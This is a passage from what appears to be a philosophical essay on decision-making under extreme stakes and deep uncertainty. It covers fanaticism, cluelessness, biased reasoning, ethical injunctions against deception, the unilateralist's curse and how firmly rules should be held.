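Now suppose the doubts are about the ancient Indus Valley, and years of research could remove them. Whatever the research revealed, the agent would prefer the safe option again. Yet without doing the research, the agent must choose the risky one. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and thinks accepting fanaticism is better.

Fanatics face the same problem. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two independent St Petersburg gambles. Whatever the first one paid, its owner would swap the winnings for a ticket to the second, because any actual payout is finite and the ticket's expected value is infinite. But beforehand, neither ticket is better than the other. So the fanatic, too, can know in advance that they will change their mind and be unable to act on it now. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general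 principles behind the Indus Valley argument and a related one of Beckstead and Thomas's are inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions of them support it.

Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite payoff beats every finite certainty, because an agent who would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a larger finite one should want the same chance of an infinite good even more. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even an agent who doubts a reckless theory must be reckless if they give it any credence at all and handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility.

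### Ignoring small probabilities and capping value

The oldest response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is low enough, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends it by arguing that people live only once and briefly, so a person who keeps taking very long shots will almost certainly never see one succeed. Wilkinson answers that moral outcomes depend on what countless agents do, and some of their long shots will succeed. That is a fair reply for odds of one in a million, but if ten billion people each took a million bets at one in 10¹⁰⁰, the chance that any of them won would still be about one in 10⁸⁴. For the reply to hold at those odds, the universe would have to contain vastly more decision-makers, which Wilkinson thinks is plausible.

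Which outcomes count as improbable enough to ignore also depends on how finely one divides them. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years can be divided into a huge number of slightly different ways those years could go, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But their rule still needs a threshold, and choices near it look bizarre. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain gain, so the rule still favours some of the bets that made fanaticism look foolish.

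A threshold can also hide real danger. An official who disregards any risk below one in a million could accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster every day, although over ten years this adds up to a chance of about one in 550.

Capping value is a neater solution, because a chance of a prize is then worth at most its probability multiplied by the cap. If the value of N Earths is N/(N + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, one Earth is worth 0.5 and two are worth 0.67. Cowen's gamble is then worth 0.51 × 0.67 = 0.34, which is less than 0.5, so the agent declines it.

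But suppose there are 1,000 other planets as good as Earth, far beyond anyone's reach. Around that number the curve is almost straight. Winning would add about 9.95 × 10⁻⁷ to the total and losing would subtract about 9.97 × 10⁻⁷, so the same agent accepts the gamble at 51 to 49. The agent accepts whenever there are more than 48 such planets. Beckstead and Thomas's main complaint about capped value is that the decision to risk everyone on Earth would depend on how many distant planets there are, which has nothing to do with the people at risk. They also describe a coin toss in which heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the cap, a rational person should refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so adds one second of misery on tails.

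Both escapes stop the largest numbers from dominating an agent's decision when the stakes are extreme, but the verdict then depends on something else that no evidence can settle, such as the exact threshold or the number of happy planets elsewhere.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Ordinary acts have unknown effects as well. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) recounts a story from the priest Max Tremmel, whose predecessor at Passau cathedral, Johann Kühberger, said that as a boy he had rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had consequences far worse than one drowning. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this problem is general. An act's effects go on for as long as history does, and most of its value lies in effects nobody can foresee. He concluded that consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right, a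 predicament philosophers call cluelessness.

An act goes on having effects long after it is done, although the philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that its effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her delays both of them by a few moments, and they in turn delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then an effect of helping the old lady.

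We also cannot count on the good and bad effects to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800. This distance grows with the square root of the number of effects, and it soon exceeds the good of helping one person across a road.

Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and argues that they pose no problem for anyone who chooses by expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might do the same, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities therefore cancel out, and only the foreseeable effects make a difference to the choice.

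Lenman objected that this argument needs a principle of indifference, a rule for giving possibilities equal credence when the evidence favours none of them. In its general form, the rule contradicts itself. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could give red a probability of one half by considering red and not red, or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves accepts this but thinks that some restricted version of the rule must be right, since medical statisticians rely on one whenever they begin from a neutral prior. The two ways of producing a dictator are so similar that equal credence seems the only sensible response. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, disputes her distinction and contends that cluelessness is more of a problem than she allows.

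Complex cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be much better than those of another, different reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Preventing children's deaths changes the size of later populations, and people disagree about whether more population growth would be good. Foreign funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Because these arguments rest on different considerations, we have no justification for treating them as evenly balanced.

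*Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a forum post that borrows Lenman's title, defends consequentialism much as Bales does, by arguing that what fundamentally matters does not depend on whether anyone can reliably track it. That may save the criterion of rightness, but it doesn't help someone choose a charity.

### When expected value is a range

Greaves and Mogensen both consider the idea that evidence this poor does not support any single probability, so an agent should hold the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves open. Suppose that a large donation for bednets will save 100 lives now, and that its effect on later population will be as good as saving another 10,000 lives or as bad as losing 10,000. Let p be the probability that this effect is good. The expected value is 100 + 10,000p − 10,000(1 − p), and the evidence allows any value of p from 0.4 to 0.6.

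| Probability that the later effect is good | Expected lives saved by donating |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1,900 |
| 0.45 | −900 |
| 0.495 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1,100 |
| 0.60 | 2,100 |

If the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth zero, some of these functions favour donating and others favour doing nothing. The 100 lives the donor is sure about matter only in a narrow band around one half.

A permissive rule allows an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Under such a rule, the donor may give or not give. Mogensen defends one such rule, maximality, and applies it to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child for roughly $4,500 by a 2018 estimate, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. Given how little anyone knows about the indirect effects, someone who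 cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* argues that even this understates the uncertainty, because it omits considerations nobody has thought of yet.

Permissive rules can allow an agent to forgo a sure gain. Suppose a second donation also saves 100 lives but has exactly the opposite later effect from the first. Making both donations saves 200 lives for certain, but each alone has an expected value anywhere from −1,900 to 2,100, so an agent who considers them one after the other may decline both. Adam Elga made this objection in 2010, using a pair of bets, to argue that probabilities should be precise.

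Greaves is more inclined to say that if the functions disagree about which act is best, it is indeterminate whether each act is permissible. She prefers this view because it explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If both options were permitted, the donor could toss a coin and feel no worse than someone choosing between two identical apples. But explaining the discomfort does not help the donor, who still has to choose.

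An agent who is averse to ambiguity can still decide, commonly by judging each act by its lowest expected value in the set. Donating then scores −1,900 and doing nothing scores zero, so the donor keeps the money. Raising the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.496 would change donating's score to +20 and reverse the decision, and the evidence is hardly good enough to fix the bottom of the range to three decimal places.

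The same attitude can also give opposite answers depending on what the agent measures. In the earlier example, an official could deceive the public to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people, but the lie would do harm equal to 1,000 deaths. Suppose the lie would halve the chance of disaster, but the official doesn't know whether that chance starts at one in a million or four in a million. Compared with telling the truth, lying adds 500 expected deaths if the risk is low and prevents 1,000 if it is high. An official who wants to avoid making things worse tells the truth, because lying might add those 500 deaths. But total expected deaths are 1,000 or 4,000 with the truth, and 1,500 or 3,000 with the lie, so an official who wants to avoid the worst total lies. Caution about unknown probabilities therefore does not by itself favour the rule against deception.

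Agents may not need sets of probabilities at all. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile credences, which makes it similar to the fragile verdicts that arise from break-even points. Greaves points out that choosing a career, having children and going to war all have the structure of complex cluelessness. Most people make such choices on incomplete evidence without paralysis. Either charitable donors worry too much, or her account leaves out what makes their choices different.

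### Whether rules escape

The effects of a general policy may be easier to know than those of a single act. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argued on statistical grounds that Lenman was too pessimistic. Certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and people have good reason to adopt strategies based on them.

Suppose that each honest act does one unit of good on average, but its unforeseen effects add random noise with a standard deviation of 1,000. The chance that any one honest act turns out well is then about 50.04 per cent. Over a million acts, the total has about an 84 per cent chance of being positive, and over ten million, a 99.9 per cent chance. A society can learn that honesty does good on average, even though nobody could show that a single honest act did.

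Moving from acts to rules helps only when the main uncertainty averages out. It does when the unknown effects are independent from one act to the next and as likely to be good as bad. This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves had already found harmless for expected value. In complex cluelessness, the unknown effect may push every act the same way. If each rescue from malaria has a hidden effect of −10 through population growth, ten million rescues will have ten million times that effect, and repetition makes the harm more certain. A policy of giving bednets is then no easier to judge than one donation.

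In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish whether a choice is the best one from whether the agent reached it by a reasonable procedure. A simple heuristic that ignores distant effects can be a reasonable procedure for a person with limited time and information, even if those effects matter most. For example, a doctor can reasonably choose a treatment based on evidence about recovery rates, without asking how the patient's grandchildren will affect history.

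Policy analysts who face deep uncertainty often use robust satisficing, choosing an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures instead of the one with the highest expected value. In the bednet example, suppose that another programme would save between −10 and 90 lives in expectation, and that a loss of up to 50 is acceptable. This programme is acceptable on every probability function in the set, while the bednets are acceptable only if p is at least 0.4925. Robust satisficing therefore favours the other programme, even though choosing it gives up the chance of saving 2,100 lives.

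In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this method implicitly depends on the probabilities it was supposed to do without. When no option is acceptable in every future, an analyst has to decide which failures to tolerate, and it is natural to tolerate those that seem unlikely. They also ask why an agent should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best robust option. The analyst must also choose the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and in the example a limit of 2,000 lives instead of 50 would make the bednets acceptable on every function.

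MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Lenman raise the worry that consequentialism may be unusable even for choosing a decision procedure, since a clueless agent may not know which procedure works best. To show that honesty is the better policy, a consequentialist needs to compare all the effects of honest and dishonest societies, including effects on populations and institutions centuries from now. There is good evidence that lying damages trust in the short run, but whether more trust improves the distant future depends on what people use it for, since trust helps them cooperate on terrible projects as well as good ones.

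One premise of the argument for rules at extreme stakes is that agents who follow rules against grave wrongs would do better than agents who calculate. If distant effects count in full and nobody can assess them, that premise is as hard to establish as the official's estimate of what a lie would achieve. A defender of rules can restrict the comparison to effects that people have some evidence about, such as lost trust and failed emergency measures. The agent who calculates is then entitled to do the same, and the question becomes which agent has the better record on those effects. Someone who thinks deception is wrong whatever its effects can skip the comparison, although an absolute prohibition may also become fanatical when an act merely risks breaking it.

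## Biased reasoners and agents who act alone

One way to judge an agent who calculates is by how often it is right when it concludes that a grave wrong is for the best. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that nobody could trust such a conclusion. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* (1903), a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore accepted that breaking a generally useful rule will sometimes have the best results. But he argued that if keeping the rule is best in a large majority of cases, breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong, and people know too little about the effects of a single act to override that presumption. They also tend to ask whether to break the rule only when they badly want something that breaking it would get them. Moore concluded that exceptions exist but "we can never know which those cases are", so people should never break the rule.

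Moore added that even a justified exception sets a bad example, because other people notice its resemblance to ordinary wrongdoing and overlook the special circumstances. The example also affects the agent, who will find it easier to approve of such an act next time.

### Ethical injunctions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the name "Pascal's mugging", later made a similar argument. In *Ethical Injunctions*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he describes an ethical injunction as a rule not to do something, such as robbing banks for the greater good, even when one has concluded that it is right. He accepts that a robbery could be for the best, but denies that someone who has reached that conclusion is entitled to trust it. He compares the situation to a lottery, where some ticket will win but nobody has good reason to buy one.

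Yudkowsky offers two grounds for such rules. One is that people rationalise acts that serve their own interests. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, on the same site, he says that people run on "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries, for example, sincerely believe at first that they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then abuse power themselves. He suggests that humans may have evolved this way because ancestors who behaved like this had more descendants. If so, a person's sincere belief that seizing power would help everyone is weak evidence that it would.

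He therefore words his rule to forbid cheating to seize power even when it *would* benefit the tribe, not just when it *seems* to. People don't recognize their own bias, so under the weaker rule they would claim that the benefit was real in their case. He calls this consequentialism "one meta-level up", since the reason for the rule is still that people who think otherwise cause terrible harm.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument depends only on the bias and its direction, not on its origin. Yudkowsky imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm their self-serving acts do to others. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, and would need the opposite rule. Real people may sometimes err in that direction. Someone who takes great pride in honesty, and would gain nothing by lying, may well exaggerate the harm that a useful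 lie would do.

The other reason is that some types of act occasionally go disastrously wrong because of something the agent's model leaves out. Yudkowsky calls these acts black swan bets, and thinks self-deception is among the worst. A comforting belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor.

Suppose a certain type of lie gains one unit in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the other. Each lie loses about nine units on average. But someone who has told 50 such lies has a 60 per cent chance of never having seen one fail, and may reasonably think such lies are safe. A record of many people's lies would correct that impression. It can also show which way an estimate is likely to be wrong, whereas a general doubt about the model does not tell us whether the act is better or worse than it looks.

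It is hard to decide which history is relevant. When an official lies about an approaching disaster, the act is both an official lie and an emergency measure, and these two types of act may have very different track records.

### How often the conclusion is right

Suppose that a certain grave wrong is truly for the best in one of every 10,000 cases in which someone considers it. The reasoner recognises 90 per cent of those cases, and mistakenly approves of the act in only 1 per cent of the others. In a million cases:

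- the act is for the best in 100, and the reasoner approves of it in 90 of these;
- the act is not for the best in 999,900, and the reasoner approves of it in 9,999 of these.

The reasoner approves of the act 10,089 times and is right 90 times, or in about 0.9 per cent of those cases. This reasoner makes few mistakes and need not be biased. If bias raised the error rate to 10 per cent whenever the reasoner stood to gain, only about 0.09 per cent of such approvals would be right.

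The reasoner's approval is some evidence for the act, since it raises the chance that the act is for the best from 0.01 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But the approval is still far more likely to be a mistake.

These inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. The table shows how often the conclusion is right if the reasoner still recognises 90 per cent of the true cases.

| How often the act is truly best | Errors in 1% of other cases | Errors in 0.1% of other cases |
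|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |

Nobody has counted how many grave wrongs turned out for the best, and people would disagree about many of the cases. The right figure also depends on the circumstances in which people consider such acts. Few people think about killing someone on an ordinary day, and the cases that come up in wars and emergencies may include more true exceptions. A reasoner who believed the figures in the bottom right of the table could expect the conclusion to be right nine times out of ten.

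Even if the 0.9 per cent figure is correct, it doesn't show that the agent should refrain. Moore compares the probability that breaking the rule is right with the probability that it is wrong, but a consequentialist must also weigh the stakes. If the official's lie would do harm equal to 1,000 deaths, and the official has a 0.9 per cent chance of being right about the benefits, the lie breaks even when the promised benefit is about 112,000 lives saved. If the promised benefit is a billion lives, the expected benefit is about 8.9 million. A maximiser who accepts that 99 per cent of people in this position are mistaken will still tell the lie.

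A defender of the injunction can object that larger claims deserve less belief, as Karnofsky argued about charities, so the chance of being right should fall below 0.9 per cent as the promised benefit grows. But whether it falls fast enough to offset the larger benefit again depends on the tails of the prior.

Yudkowsky's black swan bets suggest a better answer, because the harm done by a mistake may grow with the stakes too. In the example, the reasoner is wrong 111 times for every time it is right, so the act does more harm than good if the average mistake does more than 1/111 of the harm that a success would prevent. If a success would save a billion lives, that threshold is about nine million deaths. A mistaken lie about a disaster probably wouldn't kill that many people, but a mistaken attempt to seize control of a nuclear-armed state might. So at extreme stakes, the inference can stop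 a maximiser only from acts that could themselves cause a catastrophe.

### Evidence of self-serving reasoning

Economists have measured how far people come to believe what suits them. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to sides. After the debaters had prepared for 15 minutes, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and rewarded accurate answers. For a debate on free movement in the European Union, one statement concerned the share of UK citizens who thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good.

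Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After preparing, they differed by about 7 percentage points, each leaning towards the facts that helped its own case. They also differed by about 6 points on which side would win the same debate in other rooms. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, these gaps were about 5 and 8 points respectively. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no significant difference. More experienced debaters showed less bias about the facts, but were just as overconfident in their side.

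The effect was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, so those studies may exaggerate the problem. If an official has to judge whether a lie is more likely than not to avert a disaster, and has evidence that the chance is 80 per cent, a 7-point bias would not mislead them. But when the break-even probability is one in a million, a bias 10,000 times smaller would be enough to reverse the verdict. It is unknown how a bias about middling probabilities carries over to tiny ones.

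People also choose moral principles to suit the conclusion they prefer. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, asked 88 students whether it was right to throw a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read about sacrificing "Tyrone Payton" to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and half about sacrificing "Chip Ellsworth III" to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to take Tyrone for a Black man and Chip for a white one. Liberal students were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person for many when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. In a separate survey of 238 students, 87 per cent had said a victim's race was morally irrelevant to such choices.

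A second study, which asked 176 people about a crowded lifeboat, found the same pattern. In another, conservatives were more willing to accept the unintended killing of civilians when the dead were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no significant difference. The samples were small and the participants were judging stories, but the results complicate the case for injunctions. Some participants must have rejected the sacrifice on a principle against killing that they would have set aside for another victim, so people can use rules to justify a biased judgement as easily as they can use calculations. When Uhlmann and colleagues showed liberals both versions of a scenario, the liberals' second answers were consistent with their first. The principle they had already endorsed did constrain them, but the first case had influenced which principle they endorsed.

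### Putting the bias into the calculation

Agents who know they are biased could correct for it. Suppose an official estimates that a deception is worth +50, and knows that people in this position overestimate the value of such acts by 100 on average. The corrected value is −50, so the official tells the truth without needing an injunction against deception.

Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and asks why reasoning about one's own reasoning should be immune to corruption. An official who wants to lie may accept that people in general overestimate by 100 but decide that subtracting only 30 is enough in this case, which leaves the deception at +20. He also observes that people who think they are wiser than their ethics always seem to want looser rules. If they were correcting honest mistakes, some of the corrections should make the rules stricter. This is only his impression of the people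 who have argued with him, but agents could sensibly check their own past decisions for the same pattern.

If applied without limit, his reply would undermine injunctions too, since a biased mind also has to choose the injunction. The best defence is that people can choose rules before they have anything to gain from breaking them. Yudkowsky warns against waiting for a real temptation before asking whether one is wiser than one's ethics. He doubts that he could endorse an absolute injunction, one that applied in every possible state of knowledge.

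Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used a mock lawsuit over a road accident to study whether people can correct their own bias. They randomly assigned 98 business students, in pairs, to act as plaintiff or defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

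The researchers asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In the other pairs, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35 per cent of these pairs failed to settle. In the pairs that listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, and only 4 per cent failed to settle.

Earlier research by the same group found that just telling people about the bias made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of people who say they have taken their bias into account. But the written list worked, which counts against the stronger claim that a biased mind can't correct itself. At least in a mock lawsuit, people can correct their bias if someone makes them follow the right procedure.

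Another procedure is to look at the evidence before learning what one stands to gain. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) tested this in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, in experiments with 9,323 advisers. Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client and earned a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers also saw a piece of evidence about the quality of one product. Those who saw the evidence before learning which product paid the commission were less likely to give self-serving advice.

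The researchers then let advisers choose whether to see the evidence or the commission first, but did not always grant their choice. Among advisers who got their choice, those who saw the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them when it conflicted with the client's interest. Among those who did not, there was no gap, so the order itself mattered, not just the character of the people who chose it. But when their preferred order cost five cents, only 30 per cent of advisers paid to see the evidence first, while 41 per cent paid to see the commission first. Many people will spend money to make self-deception easier, and a safeguard that agents must choose to adopt will not restrain them. Raising the payments a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order, although even then the conflict of interest was only worth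 $15.

An unbiased calculation can still leave out the effect of being someone who makes exceptions. One example, from the forum LessWrong, is a priest who learns of a planned murder in confession. The priest could save a life by reporting the plan, but the person planning it confessed only because priests keep confessions secret. If priests made exceptions for murder, would-be murderers would stop confessing and priests would have nothing to report.

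### The unilateralist's curse

A group of unbiased agents can still do too much harm if each is free to act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth is more optimistic and goes ahead, and the consequences affect everyone. In a real case from 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

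In the model, N agents each estimate the value of an act and go ahead if the estimate is positive. The true value is V, and each estimate has an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that a single agent goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead with probability 0.16. With five agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 0.58, and with ten it is 0.82.

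The agents in this model all want the common good, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But any one of them can act alone, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. This resembles the optimizer's curse, in which one agent picks the most overrated of several options, except that here several agents assess one option and the agent who overrates it most acts on it. A group of sincere people with no corrupted hardware would still tell too many well-meant lies if any one of them could decide alone to lie.

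The reverse happens when any one agent can block an act, as when a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. The most pessimistic agent then decides, and too little gets done. The table compares ways for five agents to decide, using the same errors.

| Who decides | Chance of doing an act worth −1 | Chance of doing an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can act | 0.58 | over 0.99 |
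| One named agent | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| A majority of five | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| All five must agree | under 0.01 | 0.42 |

If anyone in the group can act alone, the group will almost certainly not miss a good opportunity, but it will also commit many harmful acts. A majority vote does well on both counts.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and suggest three ways to follow it. The principle says that agents who are acting for the common good, and could undertake or block something alone, should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

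The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve their disagreement, but it takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is the act they disagree about.

Agents can also correct their own estimates by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and an agent's estimate is positive. That estimate alone makes it 84 per cent likely that the act is good. But if the agent learns that four equally reliable people got negative estimates, the chance that the act is good falls below 1 per cent.

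Agents who cannot communicate can get much of the same protection by requiring a higher estimate of an act's value before they do it. If the true values of possible acts and the errors in agents' estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With four agents, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone does an act worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. An act consequentialist can accept this remedy as a better calculation. But it requires agents to know roughly how many others there are and how large the errors are, and to assume that the others use the same threshold.

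The remaining option is to defer to the group when acting but not when forming beliefs, or, in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest agent may decide would lift the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. It would be more practical to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if one expects that a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists did something similar when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year.

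It is not always clear who should vote. Even if two of the three people able to do something want to do it, millions of others may object. Limiting the vote to people who are able to act can also bias it, because those who thought the act harmful may never have acquired the ability. National laws don't help with international problems, because the most permissive country decides what happens.

These remedies are particularly hard to apply to deception. An official who plans to deceive the public can't consult the public first, and each extra colleague who hears of the plan makes it more likely to leak. The official can only imagine how others would vote, or set a higher threshold for acting based on a guess about how many others are in the same position. A biased official can imagine a favourable vote. A simple rule against deceiving the public avoids both problems, but it also rules out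 deception that would have done good.

### Lone agents who were right

Bostrom and colleagues admit that conformity might have had a bad record, because many people who brought about what now counts as progress acted against the views of most of their contemporaries. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

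They reply that people may remember successful mavericks more easily than failed ones, and that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have supported Ellsberg. They also point out that the curse could be real and still have done good on balance. If people were once far too deferential for other reasons, a tendency to act alone too often would have brought them closer to the right amount of unilateral action.

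*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that tribal loyalty, fear of punishment and the desire for promotion still hold people back from acting alone, and that a general principle of conformity would add to these pressures. The post names Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov as people who did great good by acting alone, and concludes that anyone who opposes an act should argue from its specific harms.

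Most of these cases do not fit the model well. The people who opposed Schindler and Tubman were enforcing genocide and slavery, not trying to promote the common good and reaching a different estimate, so their disagreement was no evidence that a rescue would do harm. One commenter on the post makes a similar point about Ellsberg, since many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, is famous for not setting off a drastic response. But Schindler had to deceive officials to save people, and a strict rule against deception would have stopped him. His case for deceiving them was not fragile, because he knew who would die if he did nothing.

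Another commenter notes that opinions may not be independent. If most of a group take their view from the same guru, their agreement is little more evidence than the guru's opinion alone. In the model, if five agents all make the same error, the chance of a harmful act falls from 0.58 to 0.16, so the curse disappears. A majority vote then does no better than a single agent. A group's verdict is worth following because its members judge independently, and pressure to conform can destroy that independence. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

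Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already controls the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Most entrepreneurs who ignore the majority's doubts will fail, but society benefits from their attempts. He argues that the curse matters most where no such checks exist, as with new technologies, badly regulated industries and small risks of extreme harm.

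One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. The scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. These checks may work for ordinary research, but they were not designed for a small chance of a disastrous escape. Because there is so little data on such events, people have to rely on their models, and different models produce very different results. In the earlier example, doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the chance that at least one of five agents does the harmful act from 0.58 to 0.84.

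## Rules as a way of deciding

People who distrust their own calculations can settle on a rule beforehand and follow it, but they still have to decide how firmly. Take the official who is tempted to deceive the public in order to lower the chance of a disaster. The official could hold a rule against deception at three strengths:

- **A rule of thumb** saves the trouble of calculating. The official tells the truth by default, but lies after working out the consequences and finding that a lie would do more good.
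- **A presumption** still counts after the calculation. The official lies only if the evidence for lying is much stronger than a bare positive result.
- **A prohibition** removes the option from deliberation. The official never asks whether a lie would be worth it, or ignores the answer.

A rule of thumb gives no protection against a fragile verdict, because the official drops it as soon as the calculation favours lying.

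### Why not calculate each time

Nearly all consequentialists advise against calculating expected value for every decision. Hooker points out that people may not know what their options are, what each could lead to, how good or bad those outcomes would be, or how likely they are. Finding out can also take more time and effort than it is worth. Someone who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles, while losing 45 minutes a day walking to work, would have done better to buy either one.

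The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a longer list, which Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, quotes as six reasons why utilitarians themselves oppose case-by-case calculation:

1. People usually lack the time and energy.
2. Even with time, they usually lack the information.
3. Their own interests and affections distort their judgement.
4. Even if they worked out the right act, weakness of will might stop them from doing it.
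5. A right act can become a precedent for wrong acts that look like it.
6. A morality that demands too much will have no effect on what people do.

Shortage of time supports only a rule of thumb, which an official with a month to spare and a staff of analysts can ignore. Missing information and distorted judgement support a presumption, because they are reasons to doubt a calculation even after someone has made it. Weakness of will and the danger of precedent come closest to supporting a prohibition, because they are reasons to decide in advance and stick to the decision. The last reason is about how much good people must do, and has little bearing on whether they may lie to do it.

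Chappell uses the list to separate two kinds of utilitarian. A naive utilitarian does whatever a rough calculation favours, while a prudent one knows that such calculations are unreliable and corrects for this. Both think the right act is the one with the highest expected value. But the prudent utilitarian thinks mostly about ordinary duties, and would no more consider violating someone's rights for the greater good than a sensible driver would consider swerving into oncoming traffic. In principle, the prudent utilitarian may break a rule when all the evidence favours it, including evidence about how often people are wrong in such cases. Chappell thinks this almost never happens, because violating rights is "practically guaranteed" to have negative expected value.

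That guarantee is doubtful when the stakes are extreme. One commenter on the essay accepted the distinction but thought it broke down once preventing human extinction had infinite expected value, and predicted that many prudent utilitarians would still endorse stealing money to fund AI safety research. Chappell allows for hypothetical exceptions such as a ticking bomb, but regards them as irrelevant to practical ethics and no more of a problem for utilitarians than for moderate non-consequentialists. But someone who believes a catastrophe is coming will not think of it as hypothetical. The prudent utilitarian may find lying unthinkable, as if it were prohibited, but the reasons behind that attitude support only a strong presumption against lying, and a person who remembers those reasons can think of cases where they don't apply.

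### Two levels of thinking

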